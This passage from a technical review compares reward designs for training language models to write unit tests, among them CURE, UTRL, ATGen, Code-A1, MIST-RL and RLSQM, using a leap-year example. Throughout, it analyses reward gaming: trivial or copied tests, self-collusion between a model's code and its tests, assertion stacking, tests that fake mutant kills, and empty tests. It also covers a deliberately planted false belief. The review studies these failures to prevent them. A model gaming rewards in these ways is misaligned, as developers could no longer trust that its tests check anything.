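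Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, for 100 steps with the simpler reward. Wrong programs then passed 42.2% of right tests and 14.7% of wrong ones. With CURE's reward, the figures were 36.5% and 9.1%. If 60% of the tests were right in both cases, $\mu$ would be about 0.29 with the simpler reward and 0.34 with CURE's. This is a useful but modest improvement.

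The reward also needs at least one correct program. If all 16 attempts are wrong, no correct program can fail a test, so the rule, read literally, gives the highest reward to a test that every program fails, and a wrong expected result easily produces such a test. Tasks with no correct attempt are probably common early in training, since the 7B version of the starting model solved only about 21% of the evaluation problems from CodeContests, which also supplied the training tasks. A developer would have to skip these tasks or add a trusted solution to the matrix.

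### A gap in the ground truth

If the ground-truth suite lacks the year 2000, S3 passes the three remaining tests and counts as correct alongside S1. The rewards for the tests of 2024 and 1900 stay the same. But the reward for 2000 true, which is a right test, falls from +1 to −2, because S3 fails it and the two programs still counted as wrong, S2 and S4, both pass it.

The wrong test, 2000 false, gets a higher reward. It can't earn a positive reward because S1 fails it, but S2 and S4 fail it too, so its reward is 0. Training would therefore make the model more likely to give the wrong answer for 2000 than the right one. The missing test does more damage to the test writer's reward than to the coder's. A coder that writes S3 earns as much as one that writes the correct function, but the test writer loses reward for writing the one test that would have exposed the gap.

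CURE needs no ground-truth code, as Wang and colleagues say, but it uses ground-truth tests for the same purpose. Those tests determine which programs count as correct, and CURE judges every generated test against that classification.

### What CURE's models gained

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 4,500 programming problems. On average across five benchmarks, the share of the models' tests that were correct rose by 37.8 percentage points, the share of problems solved in one attempt rose by 5.3, and the share solved by using 16 tests to pick the best of 16 programs rose by 9.0. On LiveBench, the share of the 14B model's tests that were correct rose from 27.8% to 73.3%. The trained models also beat coding models of similar size from Qwen, DeepSeek and ByteDance, most of which date from 2024.

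Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model that reasons at length before answering, started out stronger but was slow, so Wang and colleagues replaced the size of each of its tests' rewards with a measure of response length. Each test with an above-average reward earns the median response length for that group minus its own response length. Every other test earns the same median minus the group's longest response length. Suppose three good tests took 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens. Before rescaling, they earn 1,000, 0 and −1,000, and a wrong test also earns −1,000.

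So the good test that took the most reasoning gets the same reward as a wrong test, and a test that exposes one wrong program can get the same reward as a test that exposes ten. This could discourage tests whose answers take long to work out, and those may be the tests that catch subtle faults. The published results show no such harm overall. Responses shrank to 64.8% of their former length, the share of right tests on LiveBench rose from 36.8% to 84.6%, and best-of-16 accuracy rose from 78.1% to 82.0%.

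Tests written by the trained 4B model could also replace ground-truth tests in another model's training. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct improved about as much with rewards from the 4B model's tests as with rewards from ground-truth tests. But the 4B model had learned from ground-truth tests, so trusted data was still needed at an earlier stage.

### One trivial test and how UTRL stops it

CURE scores tests one at a time, so two tests that expose the same fault both earn the full reward. *Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2025) introduces UTRL, which scores whole suites instead. UTRL trains one model to write a suite and another to write code. It needs a reference solution for every task but no ground-truth tests.

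The suite's reward has two parts. For the discrimination reward, the developer first removes every test that the reference solution fails. The reward is the share of sampled programs that fail at least one of the remaining tests. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, three of five tests are valid and catch four of six programs, which gives a reward of 0.667. (Their printed formula would instead reward a suite when programs pass a valid test, but the text and example make the intention clear.)

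The validity reward is meant to keep wrong tests out of the suite. The obvious choice is the share of tests that the reference solution passes. But a suite with a single trivial test, such as 2024 true, would then score a perfect 1. Lee and colleagues therefore divide by at least $\tau$, the smallest number of tests they want:

$$R_{\text{valid}} = \frac{\text{number of valid tests}}{\max(|T|, \tau)}$$

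where $|T|$ is the number of tests in the suite. The total reward is $\lambda$ times the discrimination reward plus $1-\lambda$ times the validity reward. They set $\tau$ to 12 and $\lambda$ to 0.85. With $\tau = 4$ and the programs S1 to S4 as the sample, four suites score as follows:

| Suite | Plain share valid | Validity with $\tau = 4$ | Discrimination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 true | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.04 |
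| 1900 false | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 2024, 2028, 2032 and 2036 true | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 2024 true, 1900 false, 1900 true, 2000 true | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The minimum prevents a single trivial test from scoring well, but four trivial tests still get full marks for validity. Only the discrimination reward is highest for the last suite, despite its wrong test.

The exploit appeared in training when Lee and colleagues removed the minimum. The model ended up writing only two or three basic tests, which it copied from the problem statement. Validity made up only 15% of the reward, but even a small component can steer training when it is much easier to increase than the rest. Raising the share of valid tests from 50% to 100% adds 0.075 to the total reward, while the discrimination reward rose by only about 0.02 in the first round of training, which adds 0.017 after weighting.

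Without a validity reward, more than half of the model's tests were invalid. The full method reduced that share to below 35%. A separate 50-step comparison suggests that the validity reward also explains much of the early gain. Lee and colleagues used the tests to choose the best of 32 programs written by Qwen3-8B. With tests from the untrained Qwen3-4B, the chosen program was correct on 9.8% of tasks. After 50 training steps, this rose to 11.5% with the discrimination reward alone, 13.1% with the validity reward alone, and 13.8% with both.

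The main experiment used 15,249 competitive programming tasks for training and 945 for evaluation. These figures show how often the chosen program passed every ground-truth test, with different models writing the tests used to choose it:

| Test writer | Programs by Qwen3-8B | Programs by Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 9.8% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on ground-truth tests | 11.7% | 14.0% |
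| GPT-4o (2024) | 10.9% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 13.3% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3-4B with UTRL | 14.9% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-14B with UTRL | 15.0% | 17.7% |
| Ground-truth tests | 20.3% | 24.2% |

The trained 4B model beat GPT-4.1, which Lee and colleagues called a frontier model, but far stronger models have appeared since. The 4B model also trails the ground-truth tests by more than it leads GPT-4.1. Some of that gap may come from the size of the ground-truth suites, which average about 202 tests per task.

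Lee and colleagues also compared UTRL with CURE by training the same 7B model on CURE's 4,500 tasks. UTRL's tests led to a correct choice on 14.1% and 15.9% of tasks for the two sets of programs, compared with 9.7% and 12.7% for CURE's. The methods differ in several ways. For example, UTRL rewards a suite for what its tests catch together, and it has access to reference solutions. The coder's training can't explain UTRL's higher scores, because this version of UTRL stopped before that step.

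### An attack counts only if the expected result is right

A test writer can choose better inputs if it can read the program it is testing. For example, it can try 2000 after seeing that S3 has no rule for multiples of 400, instead of guessing from the task alone which mistake the program contains. In *ATGEN*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2025) give the test writer both the task and a faulty program, and ask it for one input and its expected output.

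The reward adds three components with equal weight. A test earns the accuracy reward if its expected output matches the reference solution's output. It earns the attack reward if its expected output is right and the faulty program fails the test. The third component rewards using the required format. If the attack reward didn't require the expected output to be right, the test 2024 false would count as a successful attack on S3. Under the actual rule, that test earns neither the accuracy nor the attack reward, 2024 true earns only the accuracy reward, and 2000 true earns both.

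Li and colleagues then varied the reward. They measured how often the expected output was right, how often the input would have exposed the fault if paired with the right output, and how often a test succeeded at both:

| Reward for | Right output | Input exposes the fault | Successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs, and fault-exposing inputs whatever the output | 44.7% | 62.6% | 30.1% |
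| Successful attacks only | 67.7% | 47.5% | 29.7% |
| All components together | 65.6% | 47.1% | 30.3% |

Rewarding the input separately led the model to try more revealing cases, but it predicted their outputs incorrectly more often. The share of successful attacks stayed near 30% under every reward. Li and colleagues explain that revealing inputs are often corner cases whose outputs are hard to predict, so the oracle problem recurs in the cases where programs tend to fail. If a reference solution were available when people use the tests, it could supply the outputs, and the model with the best inputs would be the most useful of the three.

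An earlier system, UTGen (Prasad and colleagues, 2025), had the same two goals but did not use reinforcement learning. Prasad and colleagues altered working programs to create faulty ones, collected tests that distinguished the two, and fine-tuned a model to imitate those tests. In Li and colleagues' evaluation on 911 faulty programs, the 7B version of UTGen made a successful attack 16.2% of the time, compared with 14.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model on which ATGen builds. GPT-4-turbo reached 23.4%, and the best version of ATGen reached 37.0%.

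Most of this improvement came on the easier faults. Li and colleagues divided the faulty programs into three equal groups by how well the untrained 7B model attacked them. On the hardest group, the best 7B version of ATGen succeeded 21.1% of the time, compared with 20.1% for GPT-4-turbo and 19.4% for GPT-4o. ATGen stated the right output much more often for that group, but this led to few extra successful attacks, even compared with general models from 2023 and 2024.

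The tests were useful for choosing programs. With ten generated tests per problem, the chosen program was correct on 35.0% of problems using ATGen's tests and 30.7% using UTGen's. Choosing with human-written tests was correct on 38.3%. Adding more tests did not improve ATGen's result. Li and colleagues suggest that ATGen's reward trains the model to find one decisive test, so further tests for the same program add little.

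### How much a moving opponent adds

A fixed set of wrong programs eventually provides little training signal. Once every generated suite catches S2 and S4, all the suites earn the same reward, and GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. ATGen and UTRL both try to keep the task difficult by changing the programs as the test writer improves.

ATGen's opponent, GPT-4o-mini, isn't trained. It repeatedly writes programs for the task, and the trainer looks for one that passes the current generated test but fails the human-written suite. If the current test is 1900 false, for example, S3 qualifies and S2 doesn't. Li and colleagues preferred this filtering to asking for deliberately faulty code because the bugs in such code might not resemble real ones. In its adaptive mode, the system searches for a new program only after the test writer has produced a test that catches the current one.

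At 7B, adaptive training raised the share of successful attacks from 34.0% to 37.0%, a difference of about 27 of the 911 faulty programs. Replacing every program unconditionally gave 34.6%. At 3B, the unconditional mode scored highest at 32.4%, compared with 31.0% for the adaptive mode and 30.0% with no opponent. These differences are small, and chance could explain some of them. Reinforcement learning with a fixed set of programs had already doubled UTGen's score.

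Searching harder for difficult programs can also make the test writer's expected outputs less accurate. When Li and colleagues raised the limit from 10 attempts to 30, the share of training programs that met the condition rose from 17.1% to 23.7%. The test writer's inputs became slightly more revealing, but the share of its expected outputs that were right fell from 74.1% to 70.7%.

UTRL trains both the test writer and the coder. After the test writer's first 50 steps, Lee and colleagues trained the coder for 330 steps to pass the generated tests, excluding invalid ones. The test writer's discrimination reward then fell from 0.626 to 0.375, because the coder's programs had become harder to distinguish from the reference solution. Training the test writer for another 170 steps raised the reward to 0.447, and programs selected using the new tests were better than those selected using the first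 round's tests. A third round brought no notable improvement.

The discrimination reward depends on the opponent's programs as well as the tests, as the fall from 0.626 to 0.375 illustrates. If every sampled program is correct, even a perfect suite receives a reward of 0. To find out whether the tests have improved, a developer must therefore score them against a fixed set of programs.

UTRL's coder also benefited, solving 15.3% of the evaluation tasks in one attempt, compared with 15.9% for a coder trained on the ground-truth tests and under 12% for one trained on tests from GPT-4o. But the 14B test writer in the main results was never paired with a trained coder, so the evidence for training the two against each other comes from the 4B experiments.

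### Whether a model can collude with itself

CURE uses one model to write both programs and tests, so the model might write tests that are too easy on its own programs. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this self-collusion in *Code-A1*. They argue that a single model that can read its own program while writing tests for it will write trivial tests, because the reward for passing them offsets the penalty for weak testing.

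The sums can work out this way. Suppose the coder earns the share of generated tests it passes. The test writer earns half the share of its tests that are valid, plus half the share that the program fails. The program is S2, `y%4==0`, and both suites contain only valid tests:

| Suite | Coder's reward | Test writer's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 true, 2023 false | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2024 true, 1900 false | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 |

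A model that maximised the total would choose the easy suite, but ordinary GRPO training doesn't have to maximise the total. If the developer compares test suites only with other suites for the same task, using the test writer's reward alone, training favours the second suite, even though the same model wrote the program. The model has a direct incentive to collude when one reward covers both roles, for example because it writes its program and tests in a single response. Using the same model for both roles is a weaker reason to expect collusion, although habits learned in one role could spread to the other.

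Wang and colleagues support their claim about collusion by citing 2024 research by Denison and colleagues on a different setting, in which language models tamper with their rewards. The main Code-A1 experiments don't demonstrate collusion. As a precaution, Wang and colleagues kept their self-play baseline from seeing the code when it wrote tests, so it couldn't collude with a particular program.

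CURE has a stronger safeguard. Its coder earns reward only from the ground-truth tests, so easier generated tests can't raise that reward. Its test writer earns nothing for a test that every program passes.

Code-A1 instead trains two separate models with opposed rewards and lets the test writer read the program. The trainer checks each test's expected output against a reference solution and corrects any errors before running the coder's program. The test writer must produce exactly five tests, which is a blunter way to block the single-test exploit than UTRL's minimum. The trainer also keeps a "Mistake Book" of tests that earlier programs failed and includes them in the coder's reward, so the coder still loses reward for repeating an old fault while it adapts to new tests.

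The test writer's reward gives equal weight to validity and difficulty. When Wang and colleagues rewarded validity alone, the tests became trivial. When they rewarded difficulty alone, training became unstable. Their main experiment used 9,688 hard problems and three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, a 2024 model. Average scores on three coding benchmarks were:

| Coder's training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
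|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.21 | 60.84 | 68.35 |
| Ground-truth tests | 56.23 | 65.14 | 70.37 |
| One model in both roles, tests written without seeing the code | 55.88 | 64.67 | 70.39 |
| Code-A1 | 56.95 | 66.15 | 70.72 |

Code-A1 leads at every size, but by only 0.33 points over self-play at 7B. The benefit came from letting the test writer read the program, since using two separate models was not enough by itself. When the 1.5B test writer could no longer read the program, the coder's score fell to 55.00, below the score of a single model in both roles. The experiments don't show whether a single model could have read the code safely.

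In one example, the task was to find all distinct triples of numbers in a list that add up to a target. The coder's program passed the human-written tests and those of the untrained test writer, but it returned the same triple twice for some lists. After training, the test writer produced `[-2, 1, 1, 1, 1]`, which exposes the fault. With five samples, however, the trained test writers had a lower mutation score than the self-play models at all three model sizes. Their lead on the combined measure came from more accurate expected outputs.

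Code-A1's 7B model had an average coding score of 70.72, compared with 68.05 for CURE's 14B model. But the two were trained from different starting models, and Code-A1's 7B model already scored 68.35 before this training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the different starting models confound the comparison. On the combined measure of test quality, CURE's 4B reasoning model scored 21.30, higher than the 19.74 for Code-A1's 7B model.

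### Mistakes that the code and the tests share

A model can write tests that its own faulty code passes even when it has no incentive to collude. Suppose it treats every fourth year as a leap year. It writes S2 three times and the correct function once, then writes four tests that expect true for 2024, 2000, 1900 and 2100. S2 passes all four and the correct function passes two, so counting passes selects S2. In the theorem, $\mu$ is −0.5 because half the tests are right and S2 passes every test, so more tests of the same kind would make the wrong choice more certain.

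*CoSPlay* (2026) describes a method that improves code and tests against each other at inference time. It has no ground truth, so it estimates the quality of both from pass counts. The method helped several kinds of models, but the paper warns that when pass counts are a poor guide to correctness, wrong tests and "spurious Code-UT [unit test] coupling" can dominate the results.

Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, studied shared mistakes by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B-Base to read "at most $n$" as "less than $n$". The model then wrote short specifications and programs to implement them, and practised predicting the output from the specification. It trained on its own answers when they matched an answer key.

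In one starting round, Chauhan and colleagues checked 431 tasks whose answer key came from running the model's own program, and the key contained the planted mistake on every one. Over four training runs with this kind of key, the model gave the true answer on at most 3% of the samples that tested for the mistake. When the key came from a program written by the original model, without the planted mistake, the share of true answers rose to between 23% and 58% after three rounds. Chauhan and colleagues note that the failure is almost guaranteed by the setup, since running a program can't contradict the misreading that shaped it. They trained on output prediction rather than unit tests, but a misreading would lead to wrong expected results in unit tests in the same way.

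Using two models doesn't solve this problem if both make the same mistake. UTRL and Code-A1 each start their coder and test writer from the same model. What protects them is information from outside the pair:

| System | Test writer sees the program | What settles which tests are right |
|---|---|---|
| CURE | no | programs that pass the ground-truth tests |
| UTRL | no | a reference solution |
| ATGen | yes | a reference solution |
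| Code-A1 | yes | a reference solution |

Even a correct answer key may not improve the model if the model almost always makes the same mistake. Chauhan and colleagues also planted the belief that counting starts at zero, so the model took "the $k$-th smallest" to mean the next larger item in the list. The outside key was right on 395 of 428 such tasks in one round. But the model gave the mistaken answer almost every time, and the trainer kept only tasks that the model solved in one to seven of eight attempts, so hardly any of these tasks reached training. GRPO has a similar limit. If all eight attempts at the leap-year function are S2, a correct test for 1900 fails all eight, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the test.

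## Rewards for catching planted faults and for the look of a test

A discrimination reward needs a supply of wrong programs, and a coder that keeps making one mistake supplies only one kind. Mutants are easier to obtain, because a tool can produce dozens of copies of a single correct program with one small fault in each. A mutation reward gives a test writer credit for each mutant that its tests kill. A test kills a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant, so a test with a wrong expected result earns nothing.

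Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MIST-RL*, used such a reward to train a model to write tests, because existing models wrote too many redundant ones. They had CodeRM-8B, a model built to write unit tests, produce 20 tests per problem. The first five or so killed over 85% of the mutants that all 20 killed.

### How MIST-RL rewards a suite

The mutation tool changes arithmetic operators (`+` to `-`), comparisons (`<` to `<=`), logical connectives (`and` to `or`), assignments (`+=` to `-=`), signs and constants. It can replace a number $n$ with $n+1$, $n-1$, $-n$, 0 or 1.

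The model writes its tests one after another and can see the earlier ones. The trainer runs each new test on the correct program, then on the mutants that no earlier test has killed. With the values in Zhu and colleagues' table of settings, the reward for the $t$-th test is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if it fails on the correct program} \\ -0.5\,e^{t/10} & \text{if it passes but kills no new mutant} \\ 3\Delta_t + 0.05\,Q_t & \text{if it kills new mutants.} \end{cases}$$

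Here $\Delta_t$ is the number of newly killed mutants, weighted toward those in complicated code, and $Q_t$ is a score for the kind of assertion the test uses. The suite's reward is the sum of these rewards divided by the square root of the number of valid tests.

The penalty for a redundant test grows from 0.55 for the first test to 1.36 for the tenth, which encourages the model to write its best tests early and then stop. The assertion score favours strict equality checks and checks for a particular exception over general true-or-false assertions. A model could inflate this score by assertion stacking, or adding assertions that check nothing new, so Zhu and colleagues cap the score. A test gets the assertion bonus only if it kills a new mutant. At a weight of 0.05, an assertion score of 60 would be worth as much as one kill.

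Finding the suite of a given size that kills the most mutants is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. The reward therefore pushes the model towards a greedy strategy, in which each new test kills as many surviving mutants as possible.

### Four mutants of the leap-year function

Consider four mutants of the correct leap-year function, which change 400 to 401, `and` to `or`, the first `==` to `!=`, and the `!=` to `==`. The table gives each test's results, with every mutant weighted equally and the assertion bonus left out:

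| Test, in order | 400 to 401 | `and` to `or` | First `==` to `!=` | `!=` to `==` | New kills | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 true | survives | survives | killed | killed | 2 | 6 |
| 2023 false | survives | killed | killed | survives | 1 | 3 |
| 1900 false | survives | killed | survives | killed | 0 | −0.67 |
| 2000 true | killed | survives | killed | survives | 1 | 3 |

The 1900 test kills two mutants, but earlier tests have already killed both, so it earns a penalty. Yet this is the only one of the four tests that catches `y%4==0`, probably the most common wrong version of the function. Without it, the suite still has a mutation score of 100%. Shorter suites do even better on the reward:

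| Suite | Mutants killed | Suite's reward | A wrong program it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four tests | 4 | 5.66 | 200 in place of 400 |
| All except 1900 | 4 | 6.93 | `y%4==0` |
| 1900 false, then 2000 true | 4 | 8.49 | `y%400==0` |
| 2024 true | 2 | 6.00 | `return True` |

The two-test suite earns the most, although it accepts a program that misses 96 of the 97 leap years between 1900 and 2299. The full suite earns less than the single test for 2024 because the square root in the divisor penalizes length a second time.

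These results depend on having only four mutants. MIST-RL's rules also allow changing 400 to 1. Every whole number is divisible by 1, so that mutant behaves like `y%4==0`, and the 1900 test would earn a reward for killing it. Changing 100 to 1 produces a mutant that behaves like `y%400==0`, which the 2024 test kills. With both mutants in the pool, neither test is redundant. But none of the rules changes 400 to 200, so a test for 2200, the only year in the range that exposes that mistake, would probably earn only the penalty.

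### MIST-RL's results and ablations

Zhu and colleagues began with CodeRM-8B and trained it further on the new reward. They evaluated it on HumanEval+, a set of 164 Python problems. They also used each model's tests to choose among 10 or 20 programs written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model:

| Test writer | Tests per suite | Tests pass on correct solution | Mutants killed | Right program chosen from 10 | Right program chosen from 20 |
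|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRM-8B | 7.61 | 70.61% | 45.53% | 45.73% | 61.59% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.12 | 74.31% | 58.69% | 44.51% | 55.49% |
| MIST-RL | 6.14 | 74.86% | 74.03% | 48.78% | 62.80% |

The share of mutants killed was 28.5 percentage points higher than CodeRM-8B's, with fewer tests. But training rewarded killing mutants, so choosing correct programs is a more independent check. The improvement there was much smaller, at 3.05 points with ten candidates and 1.21 with twenty, or five and two problems out of 164.

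MIST-RL's lead in mutants killed was also smaller on other benchmarks. On MBPP+, another set of short Python problems, MIST-RL's tests killed 70.27% of mutants, compared with 66.50% for Qwen3-14B and 61.08% for CodeRM-8B. Qwen3-14B's tests passed on the correct solution more often (80.24%, compared with 77.54% for MIST-RL).

When Zhu and colleagues gave credit for every kill instead of only new ones, the share of mutants killed on HumanEval+ fell to 65.1%, but more than two-thirds of the improvement over CodeRM-8B remained. When they removed the redundancy penalty, the share of mutants killed stayed high, but the average suite grew from 6.14 tests to 14.20. They did not test the reward without the assertion bonus, so the bonus's effect is unknown.

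The printed algorithm uses different values from the table of settings. It multiplies the score for new kills by 1 instead of 3, and deducts 10 instead of 1 for a test that fails on the correct program. This changes when a guess is worth making. Suppose a test will kill one new mutant if its expected result is right. With the table's values, writing the test raises the total reward on average if that result has more than a 25% chance of being right. With the algorithm's values, the chance must be above about 91%. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to know which values Zhu and colleagues used.

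### Equivalent mutants and faked kills

Zhu and colleagues try to avoid creating equivalent mutants, which no valid test can kill. For example, they check that a changed constant differs from the old one. That check would miss a change from 400 to −400. In Python, the same years leave a remainder of zero when divided by either number, so the mutant is equivalent.

Equivalent mutants do less harm to training than to measurement, because GRPO only compares attempts at the same problem. A mutant that no test can kill adds nothing to any attempt's reward, so it leaves the advantages unchanged. It still wastes computing time, since the trainer runs every new test on it.

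A test can appear to kill an equivalent mutant if it checks something other than the program's behaviour. A test that can read the function's source code could compare it with a stored copy of the original. It would pass on the original and fail on every mutant, getting a perfect score without calling the function. It would also reject any correct rewrite. A test that fails at random 20% of the time can also score well, because it will usually pass on the correct program, and if 20 mutants survive, it will seem to kill about four of them. Zhu and colleagues report no such cases, but their formula would not prevent them. A developer could look for them by adding a few mutants known to be equivalent, since any test that kills one is suspect.

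### Tests that preserve a bug

A mutation reward also assumes that the original program is correct. If the code under test is the leap-year check `y%4==0`, a test that correctly expects false for 1900 fails on the original, so it counts as a bad test. A test that expects true for 1900 passes and kills the mutant that changes `==` to `!=`, so it earns a reward for recording the bug as the expected behaviour. If a developer later fixes the function, this test will fail and make the fix look like a mistake.

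*Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MUTGEN, a tool that prompts Llama-3.3 70B without training it. MUTGEN gives the model a list of mutants that the current tests miss and asks for tests that would kill them. When a generated test fails on the original code, MUTGEN asks the model to repair the test. The instructions explicitly tell it to replace the expected value with the value the code returned, or to swap "assert true" and "assert false". If the original code checked for leap years with only `y%4==0`, these instructions would turn a correct test asserting that 1900 is not a leap year into an incorrect one.

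Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the code is correct and that this can produce wrong expected results. The assumption was reasonable in their experiments, where the code came from benchmark solutions, and it is reasonable in regression testing, which aims to detect when a later change alters what a program does. It is a poor assumption for checking whether new code works.

MIST-RL avoids the problem during training because the program under test is always a trusted solution. But the model sees that solution in its prompt, so it can find the expected results by working out either what the code does or what the task requires. Both methods give the same results, so the reward can't favour the second. The difference matters when the program in the prompt is wrong, as many of the candidate programs in the selection experiment were, because a model that only follows the code would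 write tests that treat the code's mistakes as correct.

### Mutation scores and real faults

MUTGEN's experiments include a striking example of high coverage with weak tests. For one function in HumanEval-Java, a set of short Java problems, a language model wrote tests with 100% line and branch coverage and a mutation score of only 4%. This was an extreme case, but the averages also differ:

| Method | Line coverage, HumanEval-Java | Mutation score, HumanEval-Java | Line coverage, LeetCode-Java | Mutation score, LeetCode-Java |
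|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoSuite | 95.6% | 69.5% | 99.0% | 58.9% |
| Ordinary prompt | 96.2% | 77.9% | 96.3% | 69.9% |
| MUTGEN | 98.3% | 89.5% | 98.4% | 89.1% |

EvoSuite is a long-established tool that searches for tests with high coverage, and the ordinary prompt asks Llama-3.3 for tests without showing it any mutants. Wang and colleagues excluded functions on which both EvoSuite and MUTGEN had killed every mutant, so the gap would be smaller on a full sample. Still, the three methods differ clearly in mutation score even though their coverage is nearly the same. That difference matters only if tests that kill more mutants also catch more real bugs.

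In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) studied 357 bugs that developers had fixed in five Java programs. They built 480 pairs of test suites that differed only by one test, which exposed the bug. For 73% of the bugs, adding that test also killed mutants that the rest of the suite had missed. In a separate experiment with automatically generated suites, mutation score was a better predictor than statement coverage of whether a suite caught a real bug.

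The same data suggest a problem for a reward that counts only new kills. In 258 pairs, the added test ran no new statements. In 105 of these, it also killed no new mutants, although it caught a real bug. A reward like MIST-RL's would have penalised these 105 tests as redundant. They were added to thorough suites that developers had written over years, so the share of such tests would probably be lower for a model starting from nothing.

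Just and colleagues examined the 95 bugs for which the added tests killed no new mutants. Better editing rules might have helped with 32 of them. In one of these bugs, the programmer had searched for the first dot in a name instead of the last, a mistake that a rule swapping similar library functions could imitate. They found no obvious rule that would help with the other 63. Most often the programmer had used a wrong or oversimplified algorithm, and changing one symbol in a correct algorithm rarely turns it into a different algorithm.

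Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, objected that Just and colleagues had not controlled for test suite size, which also complicates studies of coverage. When they controlled for size in their own study of C and Java programs, the correlation between mutation score and real bugs found became weak. Chen and colleagues dispute such controls and describe substantial confusion among researchers about whether and how to apply them.

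Mutants can still be a useful target despite the weak correlation. Papadakis and colleagues also found that the suites with the highest mutation scores detected significantly more bugs than random suites of the same size. Both results can hold because the relation between mutation score and bug detection is not linear.

They also found that fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real bugs. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* (2023) later examined 32,002 mutants and 144 real faults, using a scale based on how many tests fail and why. It found that 9.92% of the mutants were strongly coupled to a real fault, and that about half of the faults had at least one such mutant. The two studies define a match differently, so their percentages aren't comparable, but both imply that a reward for every killed mutant mostly rewards kills that have little to do with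 real bugs. The systems in the previous section reduce this problem by using incorrect programs that models wrote.

### Rewards for the form of a test

Running a test on dozens of mutants takes much more computation than analysing its text. Steenhoek and colleagues trained Codex on a reward that depends only on the text of the test. Their method, reinforcement learning from static quality metrics (RLSQM), is "static" because the program never runs. An analyser parses the test and checks for desirable properties, such as an assertion or a call to the method under test. It also checks for "test smells", which are habits that make tests harder to understand and maintain, such as repeating the same assertion or putting conditions or exception handling inside a test.

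For a single property, a test scores −1 if it has a syntax error, 0 if it lacks the property and 1 if it has the property. For a smell, the desired property is that the test doesn't have the smell. A combined reward adds the points for several properties. Steenhoek and colleagues trained a neural network to predict these scores and used its predictions as the reward for PPO. They could have used the analyser directly, but a network can also score incomplete code and could later learn from human ratings.

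With all four properties in the reward, tests of the correct leap-year function would score as follows. The last column uses the four mutants from the earlier example:

| What the test does | Form reward, maximum 4 | Mutants killed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 0 |
| Calls `is_leap(2024)` and ignores the result | 3 | 0 |
| Calls `is_leap(2024)`, then asserts that true is true | 4 | 0 |
| Asserts that 1900 is a leap year | 4 | Fails on the correct function |
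| Asserts that 1900 is not a leap year | 4 | 2 |

An empty test earns half the maximum reward because it contains no smells. A test whose assertion is meaningless or expects the wrong answer earns the full reward, because the analyser can detect an assertion but not determine whether it is true or could ever fail.

Some of these failures appeared when Steenhoek and colleagues trained Codex directly with reinforcement learning. It produced empty tests or repeated the same assertions and comments. They also warn that a model can neglect every property except the one it is rewarded for. To prevent this, they first fine-tuned Codex on tests that met all four standards. During reinforcement learning, they checked its output on separate projects and kept the version with the best overall quality.

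After these precautions, the form of the tests improved considerably. The best model was rewarded for tests that called the method and avoided conditions and exception handling. On methods from projects it had not trained on, 99.6% of its tests had correct syntax, 90.8% called the method and only 0.03% contained conditions or exception handling. It beat a 2023 version of GPT-4 on all these measures, although GPT-4 wrote more comments and more descriptive test names.

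A test that called the method without checking the result would have earned the full target reward for that model, yet 96.5% of its tests contained an assertion. The initial fine-tuning probably explains part of this. Steenhoek and colleagues also note that 34% of calls to the tested method in their data appeared inside an assertion, so the network that predicted rewards may also have learned to favour assertions, an error that would have been helpful here.

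Adding more properties to the reward didn't reliably help. When Steenhoek and colleagues rewarded all four properties, 89.8% of tests had an assertion, compared with 92.8% when they rewarded assertions alone. They suspect the model learned to write tests that scored fairly well on all four.

The experiments don't show whether the tests became better at finding bugs. Steenhoek and colleagues left compilation, passing and coverage to other research. A reward for form can make tests easier to read and eliminate some useless ones, but whether the assertions contain the right values still depends on what the model already tends to write.

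### Predicting a test's worth without running it

Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026), in *RM-RF*, also avoid running the test, but they use a model to predict the outcome. The model reads the source file, the existing tests and one new test, then predicts whether the new test will compile and run successfully, whether it will increase coverage, and whether it will kill additional mutants. To train it, they ran thousands of human-written and generated tests in Java, Python and Go and recorded the results.

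The best version, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, had an average F1 score of 0.69 on validation projects. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and balances false alarms against misses. The model scored 0.76 for coverage but 0.63 for mutants, the signal that takes the most computation. On another set of tests, written by newer models, its scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.71 across languages and signals. But even a 22B model assessed all the samples in under three hours, while building and running everything took days.

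Bruches and colleagues argue that the predictions are close enough to replace full test runs. They count a test as useful if it is correct and increases coverage or kills more mutants. These are the shares of useful tests for three of the six models they compared, first from running the tests and then as predicted:

| Test writer | Go | Java | Python | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67%, predicted 41% | 7%, predicted 27% | 19%, predicted 28% | 36%, predicted 33% |
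| Qwen3-Coder | 52%, predicted 34% | 2%, predicted 13% | 18%, predicted 26% | 30%, predicted 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17%, predicted 41% | 1%, predicted 14% | 4%, predicted 22% | 8%, predicted 27% |

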